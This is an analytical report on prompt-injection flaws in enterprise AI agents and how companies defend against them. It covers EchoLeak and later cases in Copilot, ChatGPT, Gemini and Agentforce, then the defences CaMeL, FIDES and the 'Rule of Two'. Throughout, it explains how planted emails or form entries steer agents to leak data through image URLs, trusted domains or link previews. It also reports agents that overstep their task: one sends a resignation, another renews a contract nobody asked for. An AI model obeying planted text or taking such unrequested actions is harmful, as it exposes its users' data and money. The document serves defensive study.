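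FIRST tells assessors to leave any need for a user's participation out of attack complexity, because user interaction already covers it. But both assessors marked user interaction as none, which is doubtful, so neither score reflects that the attack could not start without the employee's question.

Assessors do not treat clicks consistently either. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that NIST's database also lists a score of 7.5 for the one-click SearchLeak, while Microsoft scored it 6.5. Changing only user interaction to "required" in NIST's assessment of EchoLeak also gives 6.5. A company that ranks its AI risks by these scores may therefore get a ranking that reflects how assessors score as much as how serious the flaws are.

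### Does asking a question count?

Press accounts disagreed about whether the victim had to use Copilot for the attack to work. Aim's own demonstration video settles the question, since according to SC Media it shows the victim asking Copilot about a subject that the attacker's email mentions. The Hacker News (2025) also lists the employee's question as a separate step, and TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* describes the theft as needing "(almost)" no user interaction. However, SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reported that Copilot's automated processing was enough to set off the whole chain, and Goldman reported that Copilot scans a user's email in the background. If that were right, the attack would have worked on an employee who never used Copilot.

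The term "zero-click" came from attacks on mobile phones, and Gruss compared EchoLeak to them. In the best-known phone attacks, the device processes a message on arrival and the owner does nothing. EchoLeak was weaker because the attacker had to wait for the user to ask Copilot a suitable question.

An attacker can wait, though, because the email stays in the inbox. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each question had an independent 1 in 100 chance of retrieving it. An employee who asked five questions a day would then have a 63% chance of setting off the attack within 20 working days, so even a low retrieval rate would have offered little protection.

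Under Microsoft's severity rules for AI systems, data theft by prompt injection is critical if it requires no user interaction (its example is "zero click") and one level lower if it requires "one or more clicks". By that standard, EchoLeak was correctly labelled.

The label "zero-click" is fair in the sense that employees could not have protected themselves except by giving up Copilot. Ravia also distinguishes EchoLeak from earlier attacks in which the user had to direct the assistant to the malicious material. In Rehberger's 2024 demonstration, for example, the user asked about the attacker's email, whereas in EchoLeak the employee could ask about something else. But "zero-click" is misleading if it suggests that delivering the email was enough. "No user interaction", which Reddy and Gujral also use, is inaccurate because their own description of the attack includes an employee using Copilot.

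### A working attack without a known theft

Aim Labs showed that the attack worked on the version of Copilot that companies were using, with its safeguards switched on, and that an attacker could get past several safeguards in one attempt. This matters because companies often justify a weak safeguard by pointing to the others around it, while an attacker who can study the product will look for one message that passes them all. Three safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks would let through only one in 1,000 if they worked independently, but that figure is a poor guide to the risk from a message designed to pass all three.

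The only known extraction of data through EchoLeak took place in Aim Labs' own tests, so it was not a breach. Ravia reports Microsoft's confirmation that no customers were affected, and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, recorded exploitation as "none" in an assessment that GCVE reproduces. Reddy and Gujral obscure this when they describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized" to extract data from a production system and contrast it with a period that had no confirmed breaches.

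Microsoft was well placed to check whether customers had been affected, since the final request passed through one of its own servers. A customer looking at its own network traffic would probably have seen only a connection to Teams. But Microsoft did not explain in its statement to Goldman how it had established that customers were unaffected, so outsiders have to take its word for it. The long repair also left about four months in which someone else could have found the same route, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

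Ravia describes a working demonstration of the attack but does not report how many times Aim Labs tried it or how often it succeeded. The demonstration proves that the flaw exists, but it can't be used to estimate how many employees one email to a whole company would have affected.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft has published little about the repair, and its public description of the flaw is one sentence long. Reddy and Gujral mention recent changes that remove embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. They also refer to reports of new options to exclude outside messages from some of Copilot's work.

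SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* describes two such controls. One lets a company block Copilot from processing external email. The other, which Microsoft had announced as a coming feature, blocks it from processing emails with a sensitivity label. Both make Copilot less useful. Ravia wrote that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak. These controls may therefore not have been available in time, or may not have covered the route EchoLeak used.

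A month after the disclosure, Microsoft published an article on its general approach to defence, which does not name EchoLeak. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. It prefers deterministic defences where possible, such as blocking some untrusted links and data leaks through images. It also promises to fix each reported flaw and look for variants of it.

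EchoLeak shows that a deterministic safeguard can guarantee protection against "a particular attack" only if its rule covers that attack. The classifier was probabilistic, so its failure was no surprise. The last safeguards to fail, link removal and the list of permitted sites, were deterministic and worked exactly as specified, but their rules had gaps of the kind found in ordinary software. The link-removal rule left out one way of writing links, and the list allowed a site without accounting for everything that site could do.

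### Remedies in the case study

Reddy and Gujral recommend many measures and use a grid to match them to the stages of the attack. They expect four to stop the final leak: restricting the addresses an answer may contain, a stricter list of permitted sites, a company-run image service that fetches only addresses it has signed, and human approval before outside content takes effect. They expect four others not to stop it: labelling outside text, using only internal sources by default, checking the format of answers, and monitoring outgoing data.

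This grid's caption calls the ratings theoretical, and the paper's limitations section says there were no experiments, although the accompanying text refers to "our tests". The ratings are therefore informed opinion. One of them also conflicts with the paper's own argument. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects, yet the grid marks the default to internal sources as failing to prevent the leak. The written argument is more convincing, because an email that never enters the context cannot mislead the model. The default would still fail whenever an employee asked for outside mail to be included.

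Their example of labelling puts a fixed mark at the start and end of the outside text, a method that the Microsoft researchers who developed spotlighting had already advised against. Human approval covers more stages of the attack than any other measure in the grid, but requiring it for every answer that drew on an outside email would often interrupt employees. The measures that control outgoing requests burden users less, but they would not have helped against Bargury's bank-details demonstration.

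Copilot continued to have flaws of this general type. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) records another that October, with the same eight ratings and score of 9.3, and no known exploitation. The list of permitted sites failed again in SearchLeak, which had Bing make the outside request, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*. Bing was already on the list that Ravia published a year earlier.

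## Limiting what a misled agent can do, 2025 and early 2026

Once the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier and misled the model, the outcome depended on what Copilot could read and where its answers could send data. During 2025, researchers and AI companies paid more attention to that stage. They assumed some planted instructions would always get through, and tried to build agents that could do little harm even if they followed one.

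The poor record of filters was a good reason to limit what agents can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, noted that vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, but said that in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". In October 2025, attackers who adapted to their target defeated most of 12 published defences in more than 90% of attempts, as Willison (2025) reported in *New prompt injection papers*. Unlike a filter, a limit on the agent's actions holds however the outsider words the message.

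### What one agent may combine

Five days after the EchoLeak disclosure, Willison advised never giving one agent all three parts of the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, so a company can give up whichever it needs least. Vendors usually fix a reported leak by blocking the way out, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat's images, but they cannot do this for combinations that users assemble themselves from several suppliers' MCP servers. A single server can also provide all three parts. GitHub's official one could read issues that strangers file on public projects, read private code, and publish proposed changes.

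The advice is hard to follow for the assistants that companies most want. A mailbox is private, anyone can write to it, and an email assistant that cannot send anything is much less useful. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows such assistants, with limits. It lists three properties: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. Changing state means making a lasting change outside the conversation, such as editing a record or making a payment. An agent may have any two of these properties within one session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve the agent's actions.

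For an email assistant, Meta describes three ways to comply. The assistant can process mail only from trustworthy senders, so that a stranger's message never enters the context. It can work in a test environment with no real data. Or it can read all mail but send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change which abilities it has during a session. It can research on the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. This change has to be one-way, because the context still contains whatever the agent read on the web.

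Willison liked the rule because the lethal trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that deletes files or changes a supplier's bank details may do serious damage without sending any private data out, and Meta's third property includes such changes. But Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy input and changing state as safe. Willison soon objected, posting as simonw (2025) on the forum Hacker News, that this pair can cause harm even without private data. For example, an outsider could get an agent that answers public enquiries and books appointments to fill the calendar with false bookings, even if the agent had no access to private data.

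Meta's text describes more limited protection than the diagram did. The rule is meant to prevent the "highest impact consequences", and Meta lists false information in an agent's answer among the harms it does not address. It therefore does not address Bargury's bank-details demonstration, in which Copilot only gave a wrong answer and the employee would have made the payment. The rule also depends on someone correctly judging which input is trustworthy. A customer database contains text from strangers if a public web form can add records to it, even though the database looks internal.

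Both rules are coarse because they either remove a whole ability from an agent or require a person to approve its use. In June 2025, Willison highlighted a set of design patterns by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, which they present as a trade-off between an agent's usefulness and its security. Two designs from spring 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, control how data moves between the three parts of the trifecta, so an agent can keep all of them.

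### CaMeL fixes the plan first

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the Swiss university ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL develops Willison's 2023 proposal to give one model the tools and have another read the untrusted text. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a summary of meeting notes sent to a particular employee. CaMeL handles this in four steps.

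1. A planning model receives the request and a description of the available tools, but no notes, emails or other retrieved text. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarized and sends the summary to the employee.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. It stores the notes in a variable, a named container, and the planning model never receives the contents.
3. A second model, known as the quarantined model, reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools.
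4. The software labels each value with its origin and the people allowed to read it, and passes these labels on to anything made from that value. Before each tool call it compares the labels with the company's policies. As TechSpot explains, it can then block a sensitive action or ask the user to confirm it.

An instruction planted in the notes to send them to an outsider would fail even if it completely misled the quarantined model. The program has no line that sends the notes to an outsider, and the quarantined model, the only one that reads the instruction, can't act on it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Planted text can still influence a choice already in the program, such as which of two messages to send depending on what the notes contain, but it can't add a new action.

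A misleading message can still corrupt the data, for example by causing the quarantined model to write a false summary or put an attacker's address where a colleague's should be. Labels on the data cannot show whether a summary is accurate, but a company can use them to restrict what the agent does in such cases. For instance, it can forbid the agent to email private data to anyone the label does not list as a reader.

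Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" in two and a half years and that CaMeL "finally bucks that trend". His enthusiasm makes sense because CaMeL's protection against new actions does not depend on any model recognizing an attack.

CaMeL makes an agent less flexible because the planning model has to write its program before the agent reads any data, so it cannot plan for a request such as "do what the client's email asks". It also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool description. Kashyap and colleagues point out that a company cannot attach CaMeL to an agent it already uses without rewriting the software that connects the model to its tools. *ToolFence* (2026), which compares several defences,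 found CaMeL much slower than filters.

### FIDES tracks what the agent has read

Microsoft's FIDES lets the model plan one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, but restricts the model's actions according to what it has read so far. FIDES labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether it is trusted (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025).

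When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter version of each label. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both:

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

A summary of two files is untrusted if either file is. The agent's context has labels too. In the simplest version of this design, reading one outside email makes the whole context untrusted, and the agent cannot take any consequential action for the rest of the session.

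FIDES avoids much of this by hiding untrusted text from the model. When a tool returns something less trusted than the context, the software stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. Before a tool call, the software checks that the decision to act came from a trusted context and that every recipient is allowed to read the data. An agent can forward three emails to a colleague because the emails did not influence the choice of action or recipient.

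Some tasks require giving the planning model some information about the text hidden from it. If a user wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, the next step depends on whether the emails contain a request. The planning model can get a yes or no answer from a quarantined model. That answer is a single bit of information, too little to carry an instruction, so a company's policy may let the agent act on it. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants into a fixed form, and these go to the calendar tool without passing through the planning model. An outsider can still cause a wrong answer or a false appointment.

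Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which testers plant instructions in 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with simulated tools. They used GPT-4o and assumed the attacker knew which tools the agent had. Against a plain agent, 152 attacks succeeded, excluding cases they thought the benchmark had misjudged. With FIDES and its checks, none did. When the researchers switched off the checks and kept only the hidden variables, 21 attacks succeeded. A simpler defence, in which the model discards the tools it does not expect to need, let through 20.

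The checks also blocked a lot of legitimate work. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Setting | Tasks | Plain agent | Plain agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 20 | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 16 | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 21 | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

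When each setting is weighted by its number of tasks, the plain agent completed about 79 of the 97 tasks and FIDES about 50, a drop of more than a third. Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent, but that basic agent is under the same kind of checks. That gain is evidence that hiding text in variables works better than blocking an agent that has read something untrusted. A company that now runs an agent without such checks would see the drop of more than a third.

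Most of the failures Costa and colleagues examined happened by design. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as scheduling a payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the software refuses the payment. It can't distinguish an honest bill from a planted instruction, because in both cases an outside document determines what the agent does. Other failures were due to the model, which confused variable names or made unnecessary tool calls. These became less common with a stronger model. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, the share of travel tasks completed rose from 41% to 68%.

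Zero successful attacks is a more reliable result than a filter's score would be, because rewording an instruction does not change its label. But the result depends on the labels being correct. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no list of future attacks to work from, and if it labels as trusted even one field that an outsider can write to, the checks will treat an instruction planted there as legitimate.

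### Results from 2026

Newer models complete more tasks under these restrictions. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several cooperating agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL on every agent. Most of the improvement came from the older models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the specific attacks in the benchmark, and that large tests with attackers who adapt have found successful attacks against every leading model. The few attacks that got past CaMeL all relied on one agent including outside text in its instructions to another. The researchers fixed this weakness by extending the labels across agents.

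On a second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, which consists of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the reduction was 13.4 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on where data may go, so these figures reflect only the effect of fixing the plan in advance. Adding such policies would probably reduce the share of completed tasks further.

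*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a less favourable result for CaMeL. On its newly generated test cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With the better of two filters, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 test cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than the filter. Using the same cases for every defence also tends to overstate how well filters work, since a real attacker can revise a message that a filter has caught. Still, few companies would accept an agent that fails at nearly three quarters of its tasks.

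Some researchers have tried to recover the lost tasks by checking less strictly. *SIEVE*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues, uses software to approve actions that clearly match the plan and sends the rest to a language model, which can approve them, block them or ask the user. On AgentDojo, 0.34% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 87.63% of its tasks when not under attack. These figures are impressive, but the unclear cases again depend on a model's judgement. A simulated user who knew the task answered the confirmation requests, so the test provides little evidence of how a busy employee would respond.

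Kashyap and colleagues move the checks into the computer's operating system, where they can stop a misled agent from opening a file or contacting a server. Their system, Argus, needs no changes to the agent. Across four models, it stopped between 61.1% and 100% of attacks and preserved at least 96.8% of the agent's usefulness on ordinary tasks. Argus is better suited to agents that run commands on a company's own machine than to assistants that work mainly through connectors to outside services, because the operating system cannot monitor what happens inside those services.

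### A false invoice

A hypothetical example shows how the safeguards differ in practice. A company's agent can read the accounts mailbox, look up suppliers in a database, edit their records and schedule payments. A fraudster sends an invoice that looks like one from a regular supplier but gives new bank details. An employee asks the agent to pay the week's invoices.

A plain agent may take the account number from the email, update the supplier's record and schedule the payment, all with permissions the company has granted it. A safeguard against exfiltration doesn't help, because no confidential data leaves the company. Later payments would also go to the fraudster, because the supplier's record has been changed.

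A filter might catch the email if it contained text addressed to an AI model, but the false bank details need no such text, and real suppliers do change banks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and says filters usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind. A filter is still worth having against cruder attempts, since it costs little and delays work only when it holds back a genuine invoice.

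Human approval can stop the payment if the request shows the employee what has changed. A request to approve "the payment to your supplier" looks routine. Showing the old and new account numbers gives the employee a reason to phone the supplier on a number already on file. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, advises companies to show reviewers the proposed effect, the affected system and the destination. It also notes that sensitive records the agent has already read might leak by another route, whether or not the reviewer approves the message.

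People who get too many requests begin to approve them by habit. Costa and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue, and Meta mentions users "blindly confirming" a warning as one way its own rule can fail. If the company handles 400 invoices a month and the agent requests approval for each, the employee will see hundreds of correct payments for every false one and may stop reading the requests. If the agent requests approval only when an account number differs from the one on file, which might happen four times a month, the employee has time to check every case. The company then relies on ordinary software to detect the difference, because a misled model might not report it.

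Less depends on the employee's attention when the agent has fewer permissions. The principle of least privilege is to give each person or program only the access its job requires. This agent's job is to pay known suppliers, so the company can remove its right to edit supplier records and have the payment system reject any account that is not on file. The false payment then fails even if the email misleads the agent. But an employee has to enter every genuine change of bank details, and the fraudster may try to deceive that employee instead. The agent could also still pay a real supplier twice, which a limit on amounts would only partly prevent.

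An agent can also stay within its permissions while doing something outside its task. OpenAI's guide describes a hypothetical invoice agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and renews it so it can keep working. The company allows payments to that supplier and the amount is within the limit, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. The guide therefore recommends tying an agent's authority to its current task and requiring separate approval for any new commitment. It cites the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, and OWASP's earlier entry on "excessive agency", the risk from agents that can do more than they should.

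Whether CaMeL prevents the fraud depends largely on the employee's request. If the employee asks to pay the invoices into the accounts on file, the planning model writes a program that gets the supplier's name and the amount from each email and the account number from the database. The program never uses the fraudster's account number, though it might use a false amount. If the employee asks to pay each invoice as it specifies, the program takes the account number from the email, so paying the fraudster follows the plan exactly. Only a policy on labels can then stop the payment, for example by requiring account numbers to come from a trusted source. The software then has to block the payment or ask a person, who might approve it out of habit.

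Liang and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which one document contains both a real account number and a false demand for an extra fee. Both payments use the same tool at the same point in the plan, and both account numbers come from that document, so the labels could only block both payments or allow both. Telling them apart requires information about the supplier or the bill that isn't in the plan or the labels, so a company would do better not to let the agent handle account numbers at all.

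### No cure in sight

By the end of 2025, a government agency and a leading AI company were both saying publicly that prompt injection might never go away. David C made the argument for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on 8 December. Because models do not separate instructions from data, he wants designers to focus on safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. He also warns buyers about any product whose makers claim it can "stop" prompt injection.

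He recommends a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's invoice would then have only the stranger's rights, which do not include changing supplier records or making payments. The rule is stricter than Meta's and easier to apply, since nobody has to count properties. It would also rule out much of what companies buy agents for. According to The Record, David C noted that the author of one solution raised on social media admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

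David C also advises companies to log what their agents attempt. An attacker will probably need several tries to get a message right, and failed tool calls may reveal those tries before one succeeds. He fears that companies adding language models to their products are repeating the history of SQL injection, but without a complete fix to adopt later. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites and few sites had protected themselves, and safer designs became normal only after a decade of data leaks.

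Two weeks later, OpenAI made a similar admission about the agent in its Atlas browser, writing in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams on the web. OpenAI had built an automated attacker to search for weaknesses. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The lethal trifecta does not cover this attack, because the attack steals no data.

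OpenAI's response in December relied heavily on training the model against newly discovered attacks. It also asked users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it did not need and to read confirmation requests carefully. In March 2026, OpenAI placed more emphasis on limiting the damage. It argued that the most effective attacks had come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away information or access. One attack on ChatGPT, which outside researchers had reported in 2025, worked half the time in tests.

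An agent can be compared to a customer-service employee who can grant refunds. The employer knows that some customers will lie successfully, so it doesn't rely on the employee's judgement alone and uses software to limit each customer's refunds and flag suspicious messages. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to ChatGPT with a safeguard called Safe Url, which tries to detect when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and has the agent look for another way. OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of fail earlier because its training makes the model refuse, but it gives no figures for either the training or Safe Url.

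The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* had already criticized the comparison with scams in December. It argued that scams exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that only the developer can address. Treating the two as equivalent shifts responsibility to users, or suggests that people should accept agents that fall for scams because people do too. The article is right about the cause, but the case for limits does not depend on it, since a cap on refunds works equally well whether the customer has deceived a person or a model.

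The comparison with a human employee is less useful for deciding how strict the limits should be. OpenAI suggests giving an agent the controls a human would have in the same position, but it also observed in August 2026 that agents work at software speed and may carry on where a person would stop. An employee who wrongly grants a £50 refund may become suspicious by the third similar request. An agent with the same limit per customer could grant the refund to 1,000 false customers overnight, at a cost of £50,000, so it would also need a limit on total refunds.

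## The same flaw in other companies' products, August 2025 to September 2026

While researchers were designing stricter limits for agents, security companies kept finding flaws like EchoLeak, in which a single outside message could make a product leak private data. Between August 2025 and September 2026, five of these companies reported such flaws in software from OpenAI, Google, Salesforce, Microsoft and others. In nearly every case, the agent read an outsider's text alongside private data and treated that text as an instruction, and the product still had some way to send data out.

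### AgentFlayer

At the Black Hat conference in August 2025, Bargury and his colleague Tamir Ishay Sharbat presented AgentFlayer, a set of attacks on six products. These included the attack on a badly configured customer-service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* summarizes the others. An attacker who knew only a person's email address could take over that person's ChatGPT sessions, reach a connected Google Drive and change what ChatGPT remembered between conversations. Planted tickets in Jira, a system for tracking software work, made the code editor Cursor leak developers' credentials. Messages in Teams and text in shared documents made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak earlier chats.

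Google's Gemini gave users wrong financial data after reading an email or calendar invitation. In Salesforce Einstein, planted support cases could redirect a company's correspondence with its customers to an attacker's addresses. The company and its customers would then send the attacker the information themselves, so the attack needs no hidden leak.

Zenity (2025) announced all of these as "0click" attacks, which work without any user action, but its summary claims this only for "several scenarios". The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* also describes a mixture of zero-click and one-click attacks. Zenity's summary is good evidence that the weakness was widespread. But it gives no success rates or repair dates and doesn't identify the safeguard that failed in each product, so it is weak evidence of how serious the weakness was in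 any one of them.

### ShadowLeak

In EchoLeak, the employee's browser made the first request, so it passed through the company's own network, even if it looked like ordinary traffic to Microsoft. In ShadowLeak, the request carrying the stolen data came from OpenAI's servers, so it left no such trace. The attack used Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to 30 minutes gathering material from the web and connected accounts, then writes a report. When an employee asked for research on the day's emails, the agent read the attacker's email and a genuine one from the personnel department. It then used its browsing tool to open a URL containing an employee's name and home address.

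Radware calls this a service-side leak. A company's web filters, browser policies and monitoring of staff computers could not detect it, and the employee saw nothing unusual on screen.

The model rejected Radware's first attempts as malicious, and a further restriction stopped some requests to suspicious addresses. But the restriction worked inconsistently and did not detect the personal data in the request that finally went through. OpenAI limited the addresses from which ChatGPT could display images, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the browsing tool could open. Such a limit would be hard to impose on a research tool, which has to visit unfamiliar sites to be useful. OpenAI's later Safe Url safeguard makes more sense here because it checks whether the assistant is about to send information from the conversation.

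Radware reports that the final version of its email worked every time in repeated tests, but not how many tests it ran. Ten successes in ten tests would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 74%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time. Radware had also revised the email until it worked, so the result is weak evidence of how often an attacker's first try would succeed.

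Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware tested only Gmail, but argues that the same attack would work through any connector that gives the agent text, including shared drives, calendars, Teams and customer databases. This is plausible because the missing limit was on the browsing tool, so the source of the planted instruction made no difference.

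Radware recommends cleaning emails before an agent reads them and, preferably, monitoring whether the agent's actions still fit the user's request. Monitoring addresses this failure more directly. But the agent ran entirely on OpenAI's servers, so a customer could hardly have stopped it in time without OpenAI's cooperation.

### ForcedLeak

Many companies have a form on their website for people who want a quote or a call from the sales team. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature saves each submission in the company's customer database as a lead, which is a record of a possible customer. Anyone can fill in the form, and the record is stored with the company's own data. Salesforce also sells Agentforce, a platform for building agents that work with this database.

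Noma Security found that text submitted through the form could make an Agentforce agent send customer data to an outsider. The instruction took effect only when an employee had the agent process the lead. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak and notified Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and that the flaw had a severity score of 9.4. The head of Aim Labs described it as a variant of EchoLeak.

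The last safeguard in ForcedLeak failed in a similar way to the one in EchoLeak. Salesforce kept a list of web addresses that Agentforce's output could contact, but the registration of one domain on it had lapsed. Anyone could have bought that domain and received the data at an address Salesforce still trusted. In EchoLeak, Microsoft still controlled the permitted site but had not accounted for everything it could do.

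According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, Salesforce had fixed the flaw by 8 September, six weeks after it was reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce secured the lapsed domain again and began enforcing Trusted URLs, a control that blocks links and images from any domain the customer has not approved. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, also carried the company's statement that its patches "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs".

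Both changes addressed how data could leave the system. Strangers could still put text into the database through the form, and the agent could still mistake that text for an instruction. Noma sensibly told customers to check their existing leads for unusual submissions, because the changes did not remove any malicious text already there. Salesforce acknowledged that prompt injection "remains a complex and evolving area", so it was not presenting the patches as a complete fix.

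### GeminiJack

Noma had found a similar flaw, GeminiJack, a little earlier. It affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI assistant for companies, and Vertex AI Search, a platform for building search tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Noma discovered the flaw in June 2025 and told Google the same day. Noma published its findings in December.

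The planted instruction could arrive in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. According to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, an employee's routine search then set off the attack, which could have taken emails, calendar entries and documents. The data left through an image in the answer. Zenity traces this method to Rehberger's public demonstration on Bing Chat in June 2023, two years before Google had to deal with it.

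Google's repair went further than Salesforce's. Ticong's *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI* reports that Google changed how Gemini Enterprise handles retrieved material in order to block hidden instructions. Google also separated Vertex AI Search from the parts of Gemini that follow instructions. These changes can protect against false answers as well as theft, because they aim to keep the planted text from steering the model at all. The separation is probably more dependable, since it does not rely on recognizing hidden instructions. The "millions of users" in the title were people whose data was at risk, not known victims.

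### Capsule Security's two forms

In April 2026 Capsule Security disclosed two more flaws that attackers could exploit through forms, the first of which it called ShareLeak. In Copilot Studio, a company can build an agent that starts whenever someone submits a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files and lists. Text in the form could override the agent's instructions and make it send data to a destination the attacker controlled, as CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) explains. No employee had to ask the agent anything, so the label "zero-click" fits ShareLeak better than EchoLeak.

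Capsule found ShareLeak on 24 November 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026, according to a repost of VentureBeat's report. The report advises companies with such agents to search that period for signs of an attack. Microsoft gave ShareLeak a severity score of 7.5. EchoLeak, which worked only after an employee asked a question, scored 9.3.

Claw Times claims that Microsoft's patch did not fully prevent the leak. This is doubtful, because Capsule found the flaw before the patch existed, and an attack that succeeded in November is not evidence that a patch made in January failed. The site also says the patch was four months old, when it was three.

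The second flaw, PipeLeak, was in Agentforce, and the planted instruction again came through a public lead form that required no login. This was seven months after Salesforce repaired ForcedLeak. Salesforce replied that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that agents now need human confirmation by default before acting by email. The remedy suggests the data left by email, a route that a list of trusted web addresses does not control.

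OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes vulnerabilities that Capsule discovered and the two companies patched. Its title could give the impression that someone had used these flaws to steal data. The entry's text is labeled as AI-generated.

### SalesBleed

Zenity reported a third set of flaws in Agentforce on 1 June 2026 and published them on 24 September as SalesBleed. The attack had the same entry point as ForcedLeak, a public Web-to-Lead form, and the same trigger. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the planted instruction sat in the database as an ordinary record until an employee asked Agentforce to process the new lead. The agent then looked up other records, put details from them into the address of an image and included the image in its answer.

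Trusted URLs, the control that Salesforce had begun enforcing after ForcedLeak, should have blocked the image, but it misread certain kinds of web address and let them through. Agentforce could show the employee a message that security policy had blocked the content after the data had left. This was worse than showing no message, because an employee who might have reported something odd would have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

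Zenity found that data could also leak through Slack's link previews. When a message contains a link, Slack automatically contacts the linked site to prepare a preview, so the data could leave as soon as the agent's message appeared, even if no one clicked. Microsoft Teams had fetched outside material for much the same purpose in EchoLeak.

The third flaw let an outsider send employees fraudulent messages that appeared to come from the company's own agent. Agentforce could reply in Slack conversations without asking the employee first and without clearly showing who had triggered the reply. The flaw did not involve a leak, so closing every route for stolen data would not have prevented it.

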